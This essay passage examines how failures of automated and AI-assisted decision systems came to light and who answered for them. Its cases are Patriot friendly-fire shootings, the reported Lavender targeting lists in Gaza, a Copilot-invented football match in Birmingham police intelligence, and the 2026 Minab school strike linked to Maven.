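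The F-18 was a different case. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that after the first shooting commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that somebody could check before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode making a launcher ready was enough for it to fire. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the F-18. The system made the decision to fire autonomously, and the director apparently did not realise that his order would trigger it.

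The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The main system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic protocol was suited to a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 allied flights. With that many flights, even a tiny rate of misidentification could kill someone. The board recommended more operator control, but judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage or casualties. The board's full report is classified.

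An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley, an army psychologist who led a later review, considers this judgement hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. On his account, the director was at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone. Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode in 1992, so he has some interest in presenting the shootings as foreseeable. But *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on an army briefing that also acknowledged that earlier tests had shown unreliable identification and recommended operating the systems manually.

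The military corrected its procedures faster than it accounted for what had happened. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, though Hawley says it did not make their training much longer. He also reports that a long-standing requirement for "positive human control" had little practical effect, because nobody had clearly defined it and an operator could satisfy it just by sitting at the console.

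### Lavender: anonymous officers and an official denial

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli publications *+972* and *Local Call* reported that the army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants it could kill. The report relies on unnamed intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) summarised the report but could not verify its claims.

According to these sources, early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen a person or looking at the underlying intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said that officers spent about "20 seconds" on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The sources also said that the list peaked at 37,000 names, and that the army knew from a sample that about one identification in ten was wrong. If all this is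 true, one officer could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes.

In its response to *The Guardian*, the IDF rejects the central claim, stating that it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It describes the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected harm to civilians each time.

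The two accounts conflict more over what the software is than over the human check. The army describes what its directives require, while the sources describe what officers did, and officers may have ignored the directives. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding adds to the concern but does not show how long officers spent on each name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. An audit trail showing when officers opened and approved each file would confirm or refute the 20-second claim.

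### What inquiries in 2026 have established

One British inquiry found that AI played a small role in a bad police decision. In October 2025 officials in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, relying on intelligence from West Midlands Police. The police report mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable first told members of parliament that the force did not use AI, but admitted in January 2026 that the invented match came from Microsoft's Copilot. The chief inspector of constabulary found other errors and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. The chief constable retired that month. Officials might well have made the same decision without Copilot's error.

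A much deadlier case remains unresolved. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the town of Minab. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. Its conclusions are not binding and, as the Associated Press reports them, do not address AI.

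The Pentagon also investigated. An official quoted by KEYT, an American broadcaster, said that the investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, but that the military then looked further because the failures went back years. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It had still not done so in late October.

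Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed sources. They told The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that an intelligence error was probably to blame. The school stood next to Iranian Revolutionary Guard buildings. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that analysts had probably put the compound on a target list long before the war, and that reviewers missed a new wall and a separate entrance in satellite images. An internet search would have found the school. The Decoder adds that the military overlooked a note identifying the building as a school.

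Bloomberg later reported that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This could be consistent with the claim that humans were to blame. If analysts had wrongly recorded the school as part of a naval base, Maven could have recommended it because of that record. The original error would be human, but the software would have passed it on, perhaps with fewer people looking at the record than before. To find out, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed and when, and how long the reviewers had. No official body has published this information.

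The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Automated checks against public maps could well catch an error like this one. But unless the Pentagon publishes what Maven did at Minab, outsiders cannot judge whether the new checks address the cause.

### How the failures surfaced

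| Case | First warning or sign | What brought it into the open | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, then people who received notices | Complaints, lawsuits and a royal commission | The government apologised and cancelled debts; some officials faced disciplinary findings |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents and their lawyer | The ombudsman, journalists and parliament | The cabinet resigned |
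| Patriot | Poor results in exercises | Two lost aircraft and military inquiries | An army board recommended a reprimand for one officer |
| Lavender | Intelligence officers, by their own account | A leak to journalists | Nobody; the army denies the claims |
| Birmingham football ban | Questions about a match that never happened | Members of parliament and the police inspectorate | The chief constable retired |
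| Minab | A destroyed school | Journalists and a UN mission | Nobody publicly by late October 2026 |

Complaints revealed both welfare scandals, but people under covert surveillance can rarely complain or sue. They usually depend on campaigners to challenge the law itself, as happened with the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI. In Robodebt, the agency lost individual cases for years without changing its practice. A secret agency could do the same more easily, because nobody outside would see the pattern.

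Physical damage is harder to hide than records. The Pentagon could withhold its findings about Minab, but it could not hide the destruction of a school. Incidents are also easier to investigate when the victims belong to a country with influence. The Royal Air Force held its own inquiry into the Tornado, with access to the wreckage and to American witnesses, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, announced the results to the British parliament. The families in Minab have no comparable body with access to American records.

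Leaks can reveal decisions that leave no visible trace, but readers often cannot check what the sources say. The false report of a football match was easy to expose because fixture lists are public. If software had produced a false report of a meeting between two suspects, only people with access to the intelligence could have noticed.

That leaves internal review, which even the most secret agency can use and which often finds the problem first. Australian government lawyers, the Dutch tax authority's adviser and Hawley all warned their own organisations, but none had the power to make managers act. A secret agency could be required to send such legal and technical warnings automatically to a watchdog with security clearance. Managers could still reject a warning, but they would have to explain their decision to the watchdog.

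### Failures without a denominator

A system's failure rate depends on what investigators measure the failures against. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the 2003 campaign, or two out of eleven, were friendly fire. Measured against 41,000 allied flights, the same two shootings come to about one in 20,000. The first figure matters to a commander deciding whether to trust the system when it reports a target, and the second to a pilot deciding whether it is safe to fly near a battery. Most inquiries into secret systems do not publish either figure.

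A success is especially hard to count when it means that something did not happen. Investigators can identify the children who died at Minab, but not the civilians who may be alive because software corrected an analyst elsewhere. An agency may be right that its system prevents more errors than it causes, but it has to show this with records of ordinary cases, since an inquiry will not collect them.

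The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado lists eight contributory factors, including the missing identification codes and poor communications. Some of the other sixty or so Patriot units may have had the same weaknesses without shooting anyone down. Unless investigators compare the units, they cannot tell how much each weakness raised the risk. Knowing the outcome also makes every missed warning look more obvious than it was. Studying near misses would help. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot's automatic mode had almost led to friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War. If the army had investigated those incidents as thoroughly as it later investigated the shootings, it would have had twelve years to fix the faults.
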